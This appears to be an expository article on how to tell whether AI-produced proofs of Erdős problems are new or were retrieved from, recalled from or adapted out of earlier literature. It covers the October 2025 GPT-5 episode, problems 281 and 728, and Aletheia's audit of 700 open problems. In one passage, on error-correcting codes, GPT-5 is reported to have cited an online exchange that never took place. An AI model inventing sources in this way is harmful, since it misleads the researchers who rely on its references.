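# Telling new AI discoveries from retrieved prior results

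## What "new" can mean, and why it is hard to prove

AI systems now produce proofs of mathematical statements that catalogues list as unsolved. Some of these proofs are the first anyone has given. In other cases the answer was already in a paper that few people remember, and the system found the paper, reproduced its content from training, or worked out the answer independently. Which of these happened affects who deserves credit and how much ability the result demonstrates. The mathematician Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that announcements often don't disclose how much of the problem earlier literature had already covered. Better models have not solved this problem. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of the mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026, lists "Rediscovery without citation" among its recurring patterns.

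One of Paul Erdős's problems shows how complicated this can get. The mathematician left more than a thousand questions, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues at erdosproblems.com. Problem 1089 concerns $g_d(n)$, the smallest number of points in $d$-dimensional space that guarantees at least $n$ different distances between them. (In the plane, three points can all be the same distance apart but four cannot, so four points guarantee two distances.) Erdős asked whether $g_d(n)/d^{\,n-1}$ approaches a limit as $d$ grows.

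In December 2025 Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini model, correctly answered that for $n \geq 2$ the limit exists and equals $1/(n-1)!$. The proof is short. Write $s = n-1$. A 1983 theorem of Bannai, Bannai and Stanton limits any set with at most $s$ distances to $\binom{d+s}{s}$ points. For the lower bound, take all strings of $d+1$ zeros and ones with exactly $s$ ones. These $\binom{d+1}{s}$ strings lie in a $d$-dimensional slice of space, and the distances between them take at most $s$ values. Both binomials grow like $d^s/s!$, which gives the limit.

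*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running the agent, Aletheia, on the 700 problems then marked open. Human experts eventually found the answer in a remark in a 1981 paper by Bannai and Bannai, who seem not to have known that they had settled a question of Erdős. Aletheia's log has no record of it opening the 1981 paper, but mentions the 1983 sequel many times. Feng and colleagues classify the case as "independent rediscovery", as their definitions require, and then call it a very likely case of "subconscious" plagiarism. The agent produced a proof and people found the remark, but Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* credited Gemini with finding the remark, which would make the feat a literature search.

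### Record, access and use

Public claims about such results tend to run three questions together:

- Was the result already on record? In other words, is there a prior result, a published or publicly posted statement or proof that already settles the question, whether or not anyone had noticed?
- Could the model have had access to it, in training or through a search tool?
- Did the model use it?

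For problem 1089 the answers are yes, very probably, and nobody knows.

The questions call for different evidence. Someone could answer the question about the record by searching the literature, without knowing anything about the model. Whether the model had access to a prior result depends on its training data and tools. Whether it used one depends on what happened in a particular run, which may leave little trace of it. If the model used a prior result, it had access to one, and if it had access, one existed, but neither inference works in reverse. People often reason in reverse anyway, taking a log with no sign of an earlier paper as evidence that the theorem is new, or the discovery of an earlier paper as evidence that the model copied it.

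A language model can access an existing proof through its training data or through live web search. Training data is the text its developers use to set its internal parameters, usually by pretraining on a vast general collection and then post-training on narrower material. The text used in either phase can include a proof, and Feng and colleagues concede that they could not have detected leakage from either. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. A proof that first appeared after the cutoff is hard to explain as recall, unless a draft or a blog post circulated earlier. Live web search removes that protection because the model can fetch a page published the same day, though the fetch tends to show in the log.

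Contamination means that the answer, or something close to it, was in the model's training data or in sources it could search. Most arguments about contamination concern material that is close to the answer but not identical. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a 2026 benchmark of open problems, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces an existing solution. Towards the other, it applies or recombines known results in ways that can amount to legitimate research. They acknowledge that it can be hard to place a given solution on this spectrum.

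### From lookup to a new idea

The possibilities between copying and invention have reasonably clear definitions, and most of them have an example among the Erdős problems.

- Lookup is finding a prior result by searching while answering. Given only a screenshot of problem 339, GPT-5 Pro returned a reference that solves it on the first query, as *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) recounts.
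- Recall is reproducing a prior result absorbed in training, with or without saying so. GPT-5 apparently did this with a proof about error-correcting codes that Noga Alon had posted nearly three years before.
- Adaptation carries a neighbouring proof over to a new statement. GPT-5.2 Pro's solution to problem 728 closely follows earlier work, apparently that of Carl Pomerance.
- Recombination assembles a new result from known ideas or lemmas. Aletheia settled problem 652 by an immediate reduction to results already in the literature.
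- Independent rediscovery is reaching a known result without drawing on the earlier source. Aletheia's answer to problem 659 is essentially the result in a 2014 blog post by Adam Sheffer, which the agent did not open (whether the post was in its training data is another matter).
- A new idea supplies something that earlier work lacks. Feng and colleagues tentatively put Aletheia's solution to problem 1051 nearest to this, because they see no earlier human argument that directly inspired it, though it does lean on a classical criterion of Mahler.

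This is not a ranking by difficulty. Combining two lemmas into an easy new theorem adds to the literature, while rediscovering a hard theorem from scratch does not, even though the rediscovery may take far more ability.

Neighbouring entries also overlap. Problem 750 is, roughly, to find a graph that cannot be properly coloured with finitely many colours, but in which any $m$ vertices include nearly $m/2$ with no edges among them. GPT-5 located a 1982 paper by Erdős and two co-authors about a slightly different property: nearly all of any $m$ vertices can be split into two sides with no edges inside either. GPT-5 then added the missing step of taking the larger side, which gives a partial result on the problem. Finding the paper was a lookup and adding the step was a tiny deduction, so either label would be defensible for the whole.

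Recall and rediscovery are harder to separate, as the codes example shows. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 how many parity checks a binary code needs to exclude the edge set of every clique on $n$ vertices. A random construction needs about $n$. GPT-5 first gave several faulty arguments that $n$ was the true answer, one of which cited an online exchange that never took place. When challenged, it produced a correct and elegant proof that at least $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ checks are necessary. The two researchers found a matching construction without its help and believed they had an exact new theorem. Then they learned of Alon's paper, which contained the same result and exactly the same proof of the lower bound.

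They concluded that the model had reproduced Alon's proof without identifying the source, which seems the more likely explanation. But the false starts are consistent with both a partly remembered proof and a real search for one, and on other attempts GPT-5 set the problem up correctly and derived only weaker bounds. We can't tell from the transcript alone whether GPT-5 recalled the proof or found it independently.

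### Two older distinctions

Philosophers and information scientists studied parts of this problem long before language models. Boden (2004), in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, separates "psychological" creativity, or P-creativity, from "historical" creativity, or H-creativity. A P-creative idea is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, even if others had it earlier. An H-creative idea is one that, "so far as we know", nobody has had before. Boden's later article *Computer Models of Creativity* explicitly defines an H-creative idea as a P-creative one that has never occurred in history.

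Boden's example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Boden says the girl deserves credit for imagination even though Shakespeare had the idea first, unless an adult had been talking around the topic and had mentioned some of the key ideas. For a language model, the equivalent is contamination, in which the training data has already supplied those ideas.

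In these terms, recall is neither P-creative nor H-creative, and genuine rediscovery is only P-creative. Boden thinks historians need the H sense and psychologists the P sense. Similarly, a journal editor assessing an AI result needs to know whether the theorem is already on record, while someone measuring what a model can do cares more about how the model reached it. Boden also counts unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas as one of three routes to creativity, alongside exploring an established style of thought and transforming it. So a proof that only recombines known lemmas may still be new.

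In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, introduced the phrase "undiscovered public knowledge". In a passage reproduced in *Collaborative development of the Arrowsmith two node search interface*, he imagined people independently designing puzzle pieces that, when assembled, reveal a pattern "undesigned, unintended, and never before seen".

His best-known example is medical, and Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) retell it in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*. One body of papers reported that a component of fish oil lowers blood viscosity. Another reported abnormally high viscosity in patients with Raynaud's disease, a circulation disorder. Swanson combined the two findings and inferred that fish oil might help those patients. Two years later, medical researchers reported the first clinical trial to show a benefit. Every premise was public, but the conclusion had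 apparently never been in print. Most people would call this recombination a discovery.

Smalheiser also applies the phrase to the simpler case of findings that stay unknown because no one alive has read the article, which is close to the situation of the 1981 remark. *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* (Davies, 1989) adds another, the hidden refutation. Erdős problem 707 fits this case well. Feng and colleagues note that an offhand example Marshall Hall gave in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem, disproves it.

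Swanson and Smalheiser limit their claims to the printed record. Whether someone had already thought of a connection is, they write, a private matter that "necessarily remains conjectural". An idea is H-creative in Boden's sense only if nobody in history has had it before, which is impossible to check. Feng and colleagues find it highly plausible that people had long ago found even the AI solutions with no known precedent, but never bothered to publish them. Defining novelty by the public record leaves out some of what people mean by the word, but it allows evidence to support or undermine a claim that something is new.

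### What "open" means in a catalogue

*Erdős problems in the AI era* counted 1,221 problems in Bloom's catalogue on 17 October 2026, of which 645 were open or unresolved. The label "open" reflects what the catalogue's keepers know. In a disclaimer in *Erdős Problem #486*, Bloom writes that it reflects the "current belief of the owner of this website", warns that literature unknown to him may settle the problem, and asks readers to search for themselves before investing serious effort. In the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2026), Yaël Dillies summed up the lesson of the Gemini paper as "Thomas Bloom doesn't know every single relevant article that has ever been published". Bloom later explained there that the status now comes from a wiki that others can edit, while he sets the page's red or green marking by hand.

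The label "open" is more informative for some problems than for others. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until the website revived them. For these, "open" may mean only that one competent person once searched the internet and found no solution. The unit distance conjecture, problem 90, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026, had been the subject of numerous papers and partial results, so a full solution could hardly have gone unnoticed. Adamczewski and Bloom go further and treat openness as a guarantee that no full published solution exists for a model to copy. Bloom's own disclaimer doesn't strictly support that guarantee, but the assumption is reasonable for the 68 heavily studied problems in their benchmark.

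### What a proof assistant certifies

Many AI proofs now come with a formal check, which readers sometimes mistake for evidence that the result is new. The check is done with a proof assistant, which is software such as Lean. Somebody states the theorem in Lean's language, a human or machine writes the proof in the same language, and a small trusted program called the kernel verifies that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Adamczewski and Bloom's set-up also requires the submission to prove exactly the statement they posed, using only Lean's three standard axioms.

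This is very strong evidence of correctness. As Tao puts it, the correctness of such a proof no longer depends on the author's reputation or diligence. But someone still has to judge whether the formal statement captures the question the mathematician meant to ask. The check also can't show that a proof is new, because the kernel doesn't receive everything else people have written as input. Adamczewski and Bloom give their agents an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. If one of those papers contained a full solution, a faithful transcription into Lean would pass just as an original argument would. Comparing the proof with Lean's own library would not help much, since that library covers only a tiny share of the research literature.

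### Why the evidence is lopsided

No search can prove that a result is new, because a single old paper that the search missed would refute the claim. Swanson wrote in 1986 that a search "can never be verified as capable of retrieving all information relevant" to a problem (quoted in Shutz, *Columbus and a Sea of Blue Ideas*). The prior result may use another field's vocabulary, be in German, or appear as a side comment between two theorems. The solution to problem 1043 was such a comment in a 1961 paper, and even the published review of that paper missed it.

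Use of an earlier result is also easier to prove than to rule out. A log that shows the model opening the old paper and copying its argument proves use, but if the paper doesn't appear in the log, the model may still have recalled it from training. Only lack of access can come close to being proven, when the answer did not exist in any public form before the model's cutoff and the model had no connection to the web.

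A failed literature search is still some evidence of novelty. After GPT-5's early successes, Bloom, Tao and others began noting on the Erdős site when language models had looked for a solution to a problem and found none. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* calls such a note a "soft certificate" that the literature probably holds no answer. Feng and colleagues describe their own novelty labels as at best an upper bound, and their count of new autonomous solutions did fall, from nine at one stage to five by publication.

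## Announced solutions that were already in the literature

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. All ten solutions were already in print. Over the next three months people announced AI proofs of at least five more Erdős problems that turned out to have prior results. Those later cases are harder to judge because the systems wrote proofs instead of citing a paper.

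### The ten problems of October 2025

The episode started when the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney, who had been trying ChatGPT to search the literature, gave it problem 339. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers whose sums cover every large integer. The model "just told me there was a reference", he said to Scientific American. Erdős and Ronald Graham had raised the problem in a 100-page paper with roughly 700 citations, so a person might have had to sort through hundreds of papers to find the right one.

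On 11 October Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI joked, accurately, that GPT-5 Pro had "solved" the problem "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago". Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then reported ten problems "listed as open". Weil called them "previously unsolved" and "open for decades". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) gives the posts in that order, and each later post drops a qualification from the one before.

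Bloom replied on 17 October that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found references he hadn't known about, and he thought its ability to search the literature was impressive enough without calling it something else. Weil's post came down, and OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologised (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). The correction took hours, which is unusually fast, partly because Bloom, who had labelled the problems "open", read the announcement.

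Bubeck also deleted a post and said people had misunderstood him. The AI critic Marcus, in *Erdosgate*, says he knows nobody who believes that explanation. Bubeck has a point about his post of 11 October, in which he said plainly that somebody had solved the problem long before. Weil's wording is much harder to read as a report of a literature search.

Sawhney and Sellke had done a useful literature search, which they describe in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*. For every problem labeled open, they gave GPT-5 a link or screenshot and told it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress, whatever the label said. OpenAI's internal tools let them send many queries in parallel, and GPT-5 filtered the replies. They found published solutions to ten problems, noteworthy partial results on ten more (the posts had said eleven), and a correction to a misprint in problem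 1041. They saw no case in which GPT-5 falsely claimed to have found a correct reference, though it sometimes overstated partial progress.

A keyword search would probably have missed the solution to Problem 515. Let $f$ be an entire function (one that a power series defines on the whole complex plane) that isn't a polynomial. Erdős asked whether there is a path to infinity along which $\int |f(z)|^{-\lambda}\,|dz|$ is finite for every $\lambda > 0$. GPT-5 found the answer in a 1984 paper that mentions neither Erdős nor his question. The paper studies integrals of $e^{-F}$, where $F$ is subharmonic, meaning that its value at the centre of a circle is at most its average around the circle. The function $\lambda\log|f|$ is subharmonic, and substituting it for $F$ gives Erdős's integral.

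$\log|f|$ is minus infinity wherever $f$ is zero, and some definitions of "subharmonic" exclude that, so Sawhney and Sellke had to check which definition the 1984 paper used. GPT-5 pointed them to the relevant passages. For problem 1043, which was settled in a side comment, an earlier paper in German contained most of the work, and GPT-5 translated and explained it to them.

As a graduate student, Sawhney had spent time on problem 490 and recommended it to other students before finding that "On a problem of P. Erdős", a 1976 paper, had already solved it.

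One item in their report, problem 848, did involve new mathematics, but it was not among the ten. Sawhney and Sellke settled it using an idea from GPT-5 and earlier suggestions from commenters on Bloom's site.

### Four proofs from the following winter

By December people were using AI systems to write proofs for problems on the list. Several used Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that produces proofs in Lean, to find an argument or to formalise one produced by another model.

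Problem 1026 grew out of a theorem of Erdős and George Szekeres that any $k^2$ different numbers, in any order, include $k$ that steadily increase or steadily decrease. Erdős asked, loosely, what happens if you add up the chosen numbers instead of counting them. Contributors to Bloom's site settled on a precise version. If $k^2$ different positive numbers add up to 1, must some increasing or decreasing selection, taken in order, add up to at least $1/k$? Aristotle proved that it must, but Tidor, Wang and Yang had already done so in 2016. Their paper is about coloured paths in tournaments (networks with an arrow between every two points), and most people wouldn't look there for a question about sums.

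Problem 333 asks whether every set of integers with density zero fits inside the pairwise sums of some set $B$ whose number of members up to $N$ is negligible compared with $\sqrt{N}$. The answer is no. If $B$ has at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$ members up to $N$, they have at most $\varepsilon^2 N$ pairwise sums. A random set that isn't too sparse has almost no chance of falling entirely among those sums, and there are so few possible choices of $B$ that the chance stays tiny even across all of them. Erdős himself had published this answer with Donald Newman in 1977, but it had been forgotten.

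Problem 897 is about additive functions, which satisfy $f(ab) = f(a) + f(b)$ whenever $a$ and $b$ share no factor. Suppose $f(p^k)/\log(p^k)$ takes arbitrarily large values as $p^k$ runs over the prime powers. Must $(f(n+1)-f(n))/\log n$ also take arbitrarily large values? In 2025 an AI agent from the start-up Archivara found a counterexample, and Aristotle formalised it. Commenters on the problem's page then brought up a 1981 paper by Eduard Wirsing with an essentially identical construction.

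Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 897*, an entry in a collection of conjectures written in Lean, credits Wirsing and describes the construction as "rediscovered by Archivara". "Rediscovered" implies that the agent didn't recall Wirsing's paper, but the entry gives no evidence of that. The entry also lists as open a variant in which $f(p^k)$ always equals $f(p)$ or always equals $k f(p)$. The known counterexample satisfies neither condition, so Wirsing and the agent both answered the easier question.

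In January 2026 Neel Somani gave GPT-5.2 Pro problem 397. Can a product of central binomial coefficients $\binom{2m}{m}$ equal another such product, with all the indices different, in infinitely many ways? The model's proof said yes, and Aristotle formalised it. One family that works, for any $a \geq 2$ and $c = 8a^2 + 8a + 1$, is

$$\binom{2a}{a}\binom{4a+4}{2a+2}\binom{2c}{c} = \binom{2a+2}{a+1}\binom{4a}{2a}\binom{2c+2}{c+1}.$$

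To check this, note that $\binom{2n+2}{n+1}$ is $2(2n+1)/(n+1)$ times $\binom{2n}{n}$. After cancelling, the identity reduces to

$$\frac{(4a+1)(4a+3)}{(2a+1)^2} = \frac{2(2c+1)}{c+1},$$

which holds because $2c+1 = (4a+1)(4a+3)$ and $c+1 = 2(2a+1)^2$.

eWeek's *GPT-5.2 Just Solved a 30-Year Math Problem* reported that Tao had accepted the proof, and contrasted it with the October episode on the grounds that this one was original. But China had used the problem in 2012 in the test that selects its team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A specialist checking whether a research question is open wouldn't normally look through old competition papers. Language models, on the other hand, have probably seen a great many of them, so recall is a serious possibility here, though nobody has shown it.

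### Problem 281 and Rogers's theorem

Somani's next success, on problem 281, looked better. Erdős and Graham posed the problem in 1980. It starts with infinitely many fixed moduli $n_1 < n_2 < \dots$. For each $n_i$, you choose a remainder $a_i$ and cross out every integer that leaves that remainder on division by $n_i$. Suppose that the integers not crossed out have density zero, whichever remainders you choose. Erdős and Graham asked whether, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a $k$ such that the first $k$ moduli alone always leave a proportion smaller than $\varepsilon$.

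A correct proof that the answer is yes has to use the assumption about *all* choices of remainders. For an individual choice, an infinite process can remove every integer without removing most of them by any finite stage. For example, take the moduli $4, 16, 64, \dots$ and list the integers in some order. At step $i$, cross out the residue class modulo $4^i$ that contains the $i$th integer on the list. Every integer is eventually crossed out, but the proportion removed by any finite stage is less than $\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \tfrac1{64} + \dots = \tfrac13$.

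GPT-5.2 Pro did this with ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of a repeated step. In outline:

1. Suppose the answer is no. Then there is an $\varepsilon$ such that for every $k$ some choice of remainders leaves at least $\varepsilon$ of the integers after $k$ steps. Each modulus has only finitely many remainders, so a compactness argument gives one infinite choice $a_1, a_2, \dots$ that leaves at least $\varepsilon$ after every finite stage.
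2. Enlarge the integers to the profinite integers, a compact space in which each point is a consistent list of remainders for all moduli at once. This space has a natural notion of probability. The set $U$ of points that survive all the crossings-out has probability at least $\varepsilon$.
3. Start at a point $x$ and keep adding 1. By Birkhoff's ergodic theorem, for almost every $x$ the proportion of time spent in $U$ equals the probability of $U$.
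4. Pick such an $x$ and replace each $a_i$ by $a_i - x$. The positive integers that survive the new choice are those $m$ for which $x + m$ lies in $U$, and they have density at least $\varepsilon$. This contradicts the assumption that every choice leaves density zero.

The absence of mistakes impressed Tao more than the method did. He thought earlier models would almost certainly have made mistakes when exchanging limits or quantifiers. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that he called the result "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem.

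Shortly afterwards KoishiChan, a pseudonymous contributor to Bloom's forum, noticed that the answer follows from two old theorems. Claude Ambrose Rogers proved the first, that for any finite list of moduli, the crossings-out remove the fewest integers when every remainder is zero. With moduli 2 and 4, for example, remainders 0 and 0 remove half of the integers, because every multiple of 4 is already even, while remainders 0 and 1 remove three quarters. The second, a 1936 result of Harold Davenport and Erdős about sets of multiples, implies that if the multiples of all the $n_i$ together have density 1, then the density of the multiples of $n_1, \dots, n_k$ approaches 1 as $k$ grows.

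The proof of Problem 281 then takes two lines. When every remainder is zero, the hypothesis and the 1936 result together give a $k$ for which the integers left uncovered by the first $k$ moduli have density less than $\varepsilon$. By Rogers's theorem, no other choice of remainders for these moduli leaves a larger density uncovered.

Rogers's theorem was not well known, unlike the 1936 theorem. Heini Halberstam and Klaus Roth printed it on pages 242 to 244 of a 1966 book, noting in a footnote that Rogers had communicated the unpublished result to them. Tao could find only three later papers that mention it. One is a 2007 paper by five specialists, who learned of the theorem only when Gérald Tenenbaum told them about it. Tao had not known of it either. When he wrote to Tenenbaum about problem 281, Tenenbaum suspected that somebody had altered the question, since the answer was so readily available.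 Tao thought it possible that Erdős had not had Rogers's theorem in mind in 1980. The whole sequence took days, and Tao had written a blog post on the theorem by 19 January 2026.

This case reflects much better on the model than the October ones. The answer already followed from two known theorems, but only someone who knew to combine them would have found it, and one of them apparently wasn't available online. The proof also used a different approach from the one in the literature, so GPT-5.2 Pro probably wasn't reproducing the Rogers argument, although it could have seen a similar ergodic proof of something else.

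### Problem 728, where the search found only relatives

Earlier that month, Tao had announced what he called a milestone. Kevin Barreto had used GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle to settle problem 728, and nobody could find a prior solution. Tao noted in the same post that people had later found prior solutions to most of the problems AI had solved earlier.

The problem is to determine how large the gap $k = a + b - n$ can be when $a!\,b!$ divides $n!\,k!$. The original wording allows trivial answers, since very large $a$ and $b$ make $k$ as large as you like. Contributors to Bloom's site inferred what Erdős had intended and required $a$ and $b$ to stay below $(1-\varepsilon)n$. The AI proof shows that, for any constant $C$, $k$ can then be about $C \log n$ for infinitely many $n$.

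Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, translates the Lean proof into ordinary mathematics. Setting $n = 2m$, $b = m$ and $a = m + k$ turns the condition into

$$\binom{m+k}{k} \;\Big|\; \binom{2m}{m}.$$

To prove a divisibility like this, you check each prime $p$ separately. By Kummer's theorem, the exponent of the highest power of $p$ dividing $\binom{2m}{m}$ is the number of carries when you add $m$ to itself in base $p$. So the proof needs an $m$ that produces many carries for every prime up to $2k$, and for which none of $m+1, \dots, m+k$ is divisible by an unusually high power of such a prime. For larger primes, the required divisibility holds automatically. A counting argument shows that the values of $m$ between $M$ and $2M$ that fail either condition don't fill the interval, so a suitable $m$ exists.

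Carl Pomerance had used Kummer's theorem in much the same way in 2014 to show that for each fixed $k$, the number $m + k$ divides $\binom{2m}{m}$ for almost all $m$. Sothanaphan points out that $k$ now grows with $m$ and that the divisor is a binomial coefficient instead of $m + k$. Neither difference changes the basic method, and Pomerance soon wrote a note extending his earlier work to reach similar results.

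An even closer result appeared in the published solutions to a question of Erdős in the problem section of a Swiss mathematics journal. They show that, for a small enough constant $C$ and $k = \lfloor C\log m \rfloor$, the product $(m+1)\cdots(m+k)$ divides $\binom{2m}{m}$ for almost all $m$. Since $\binom{m+k}{k}$ divides that product, problem 728 follows immediately for small constants, though the AI proof was needed for large ones.

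The search for a prior result has turned up no earlier solution to problem 728, but that is weak evidence of originality. Tao pointed out that the community had reconstructed the intended question only in the previous few months, so few people can have tried to solve it in that form. A specialist who knew Pomerance's paper might well have solved it quickly. In March 2026, Tao added a note about Pomerance to his announcement, but he still credited the AI proof as the first to address the problem explicitly. Modified versions of the argument also settled problems 729 and 401.

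### Tao's wiki

Tao keeps a public wiki of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. In January 2026, its first section listed AI solutions with no known equivalent in the literature, and its second listed AI solutions to problems that turned out to have been settled in the literature already. The wiki also tracks other kinds of AI help, including literature searches. Drawing on the wiki, Scientific American reported in early 2026 that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" since October, mostly through literature searches like the ones Sawhney and Sellke ran.

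Problem 281 went into the first section, then into the second after KoishiChan found the connection to Rogers. Tao added that the new proof was still rather different from the one in the literature. The sections separate problems by whether the answer was already on record, so an original proof of a known result goes in the same place as a copied one.

Entries also tend to move only from the first section to the second, because finding one old paper that contains the solution is enough to move it. A recent entry in the first section therefore deserves less confidence than one that people have spent months trying to match to earlier work.

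The wiki lists several caveats. The problems differ enormously in difficulty, and almost nobody has tried some of them. Erdős misstated some questions, so a solution can be technically correct but miss the point, as happened with the first version of Problem 728. Most failed attempts go unrecorded.

### Why the same thing kept happening

Most of these problems had received very little attention. According to eWeek, Tao described the ones that AI was solving in January as the "lowest-hanging fruit". When hardly anyone is working on a question, an answer in a paper on something else is likely to go unnoticed.

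Some of the earlier sources were also in places researchers seldom check, such as a competition paper or a footnoted theorem in an old book. The answer to Problem 281 follows from two sources together, but neither one contains it.

A Lean proof can settle correctness on the day it appears, and the announcement tends to follow straight away. The literature search tends to come later because it depends on volunteers with the right background. KoishiChan connected Erdős Problem 281 to earlier work and did the literature search for Problem 728. If one or two such people had been busy that winter, some of these results might have been considered new for much longer.

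Tao wrote in January 2026 that, in the early cases, the solutions AI produced entirely by itself were short and mostly followed standard techniques, and that for many of them somebody found a very similar result with a similar proof. More difficult or more novel solutions, he wrote, involved more human work. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture that May shows that this pattern no longer holds in general, but it still fairly describes the problems in this section.

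We can't tell from these cases how often an announced AI solution has a prior result. Five of the winter's announcements did and Problem 728 apparently didn't, but five out of six isn't a meaningful rate, since the five became well known because somebody found the earlier source. People also search harder for earlier sources when a claim is well publicized, so a less publicized claim may have one that nobody has looked for.

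The number of attempts is missing too. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven have tried to supply it with *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a database of attempts on Erdős problems and MathOverflow questions, most of them by GPT-5.2 Pro. The Decoder gives the success rate on the Erdős problems as one to two percent. This rate shows that most attempts fail, but it gives little indication of how many of the solutions are new. Finding that out requires fixing a list of problems in advance, running a system on all of them and checking every apparent success against the literature, as Google DeepMind did with its 700 problems.

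## Audits of whole lists of problems

Between 2 and 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then marked as open. On Tao's advice, they also reported the failures prominently, so readers can work out how often an apparent solution was new. Thirteen responses correctly answered the question Erdős meant to ask. In five of these, Aletheia pointed to a published solution. In the other eight, it gave a proof without citing one, and people have found prior results for four of those.

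### From 700 problems to 13

Aletheia includes a verifier that tries to catch errors in draft solutions written in ordinary mathematical prose. Of 700 responses, the verifier passed 212. The team had too few experts to grade all 700, so the 488 rejected responses may include correct solutions. Mathematicians who mostly worked in other fields narrowed the 212 to 27, accepting some misjudgments for the sake of speed. Specialists then reviewed the 27 and consulted outside experts when a proof was correct but might not be new.

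| Outcome | Responses |
|---|---|
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a question Erdős didn't intend | 50 |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 |
| Total past the verifier | 212 |

Of the 200 gradable responses, 63 (31.5%) were mathematically correct, but only 13 (6.5%) were useful answers. Many of the other 50 correct responses were trivial. Usually Aletheia had read a technical term in a legitimate sense that differed from the one on Bloom's site, because nobody had given it the site's conventions. For example, it mixed up two kinds of convolution. In other cases, the site or Erdős himself had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy.

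*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs. The 13 include solutions that Aletheia only found in existing papers, and the 700 are problems labeled open that nobody had independently confirmed to be open. Counting only the four apparently new results lowers the rate to about 0.6% and removes the retrieved solutions, but the total of 700 still includes some problems that had already been solved when the run began.

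### Two new solutions and two partial ones

Feng and colleagues think most highly of Aletheia's solution to problem 1051. Aletheia proved that, for whole numbers $a_1 < a_2 < \dots$, the sum $\frac{1}{a_1a_2} + \frac{1}{a_2a_3} + \dots$ is irrational if $a_n^{1/2^n}$ eventually stays above some constant greater than 1. This condition makes the number of digits in $a_n$ grow at least in proportion to $2^n$. Without it, the sum can be rational. For example, it is exactly 1 when $a_n = n$.

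1. Suppose the total is a fraction $p/q$. Let $P_n = a_1a_2\cdots a_n$, and let $R_n$ be the sum from the $n$th term onwards. Multiplying by $qP_n$ clears the denominators of $p/q$ and of all the earlier terms, so $qP_nR_n$ is a positive whole number. Hence $R_n \geq 1/(qP_n)$.
2. Because the $a_n$ are increasing whole numbers, $R_{n+1} \leq 1/a_{n+1}$. Putting this into $R_n = \frac{1}{a_na_{n+1}} + R_{n+1}$ and using step 1 gives $a_{n+1} \leq 2qP_n$.
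3. It follows that $P_{n+1} \leq 2qP_n^2$. With growth capped in this way, $P_n^{1/2^n}$ has to approach a limit. Since $a_n = P_n/P_{n-1}$, $a_n^{1/2^n}$ approaches the square root of that limit. Call the square root $L$. By assumption, $L > 1$.
4. The term $\frac{1}{a_na_{n+1}}$ is now roughly $L^{-3\cdot 2^n}$, and so is $R_n$. Step 1 therefore needs $P_n$ to be at least about $L^{3\cdot 2^n}$, but step 3 makes it about $L^{2\cdot 2^n}$. For large $n$ that is a contradiction.

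Four of five mathematicians accepted Aletheia's original version of this proof, but the fifth rejected it because one step appealed to unspecified "standard comparison theorems". Because they disagreed, the paper prints the proof from a later run. Kevin Barreto has since formalised the solution in Lean, and *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes an automated formalisation of the follow-up paper that generalises it. These formalisations leave little doubt that the result is correct. The case for its novelty is still that the team knew of work on closely related problems but found none that fully settled this one.

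The other complete solution, to problem 652, relies much more on existing work. Suppose that $k$ of $n$ points in the plane each have fewer than $\alpha\sqrt{n}$ different distances to the rest. Erdős asked, in effect, whether $\alpha$ has to grow with $k$. If we draw circles around each of the $k$ points, one for each of its distances to the rest, there are fewer than $k\alpha\sqrt{n}$ circles, and each remaining point lies on $k$ of them. A 1998 theorem of Pach and Sharir limits how often points can lie on circles in such an arrangement, so $\alpha$ must be at least a constant times $k^{1/4}$. Aletheia had the right argument but the wrong exponents, and it attributed the theorem to a 1992 paper in which the team could find no such result.

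Problem 654, one of the two partial solutions, is whether, given $n$ points in the plane with no four on a circle, some point must have nearly $n$ different distances to the others. Aletheia found a counterexample with points at $\pm 3^k$ on the vertical axis and $\pm 2^k$ on the horizontal axis, for $m$ consecutive values of $k$ starting at 10, so that $n = 4m$. A circle through four of these points would have to pass through two on each axis. By elementary geometry, a product of powers of 3 would then equal a product of powers of 2, which is impossible.

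Now stand at any point on the vertical axis. The $2m$ points on the horizontal axis form mirror-image pairs at equal distances, so they contribute only $m$ distances. The other points on the vertical axis contribute at most $2m - 1$. The total is less than $\tfrac34 n$, and the same count works from the horizontal axis. (The published proof also shows that the two sets of distances never overlap, which the bound doesn't need.)

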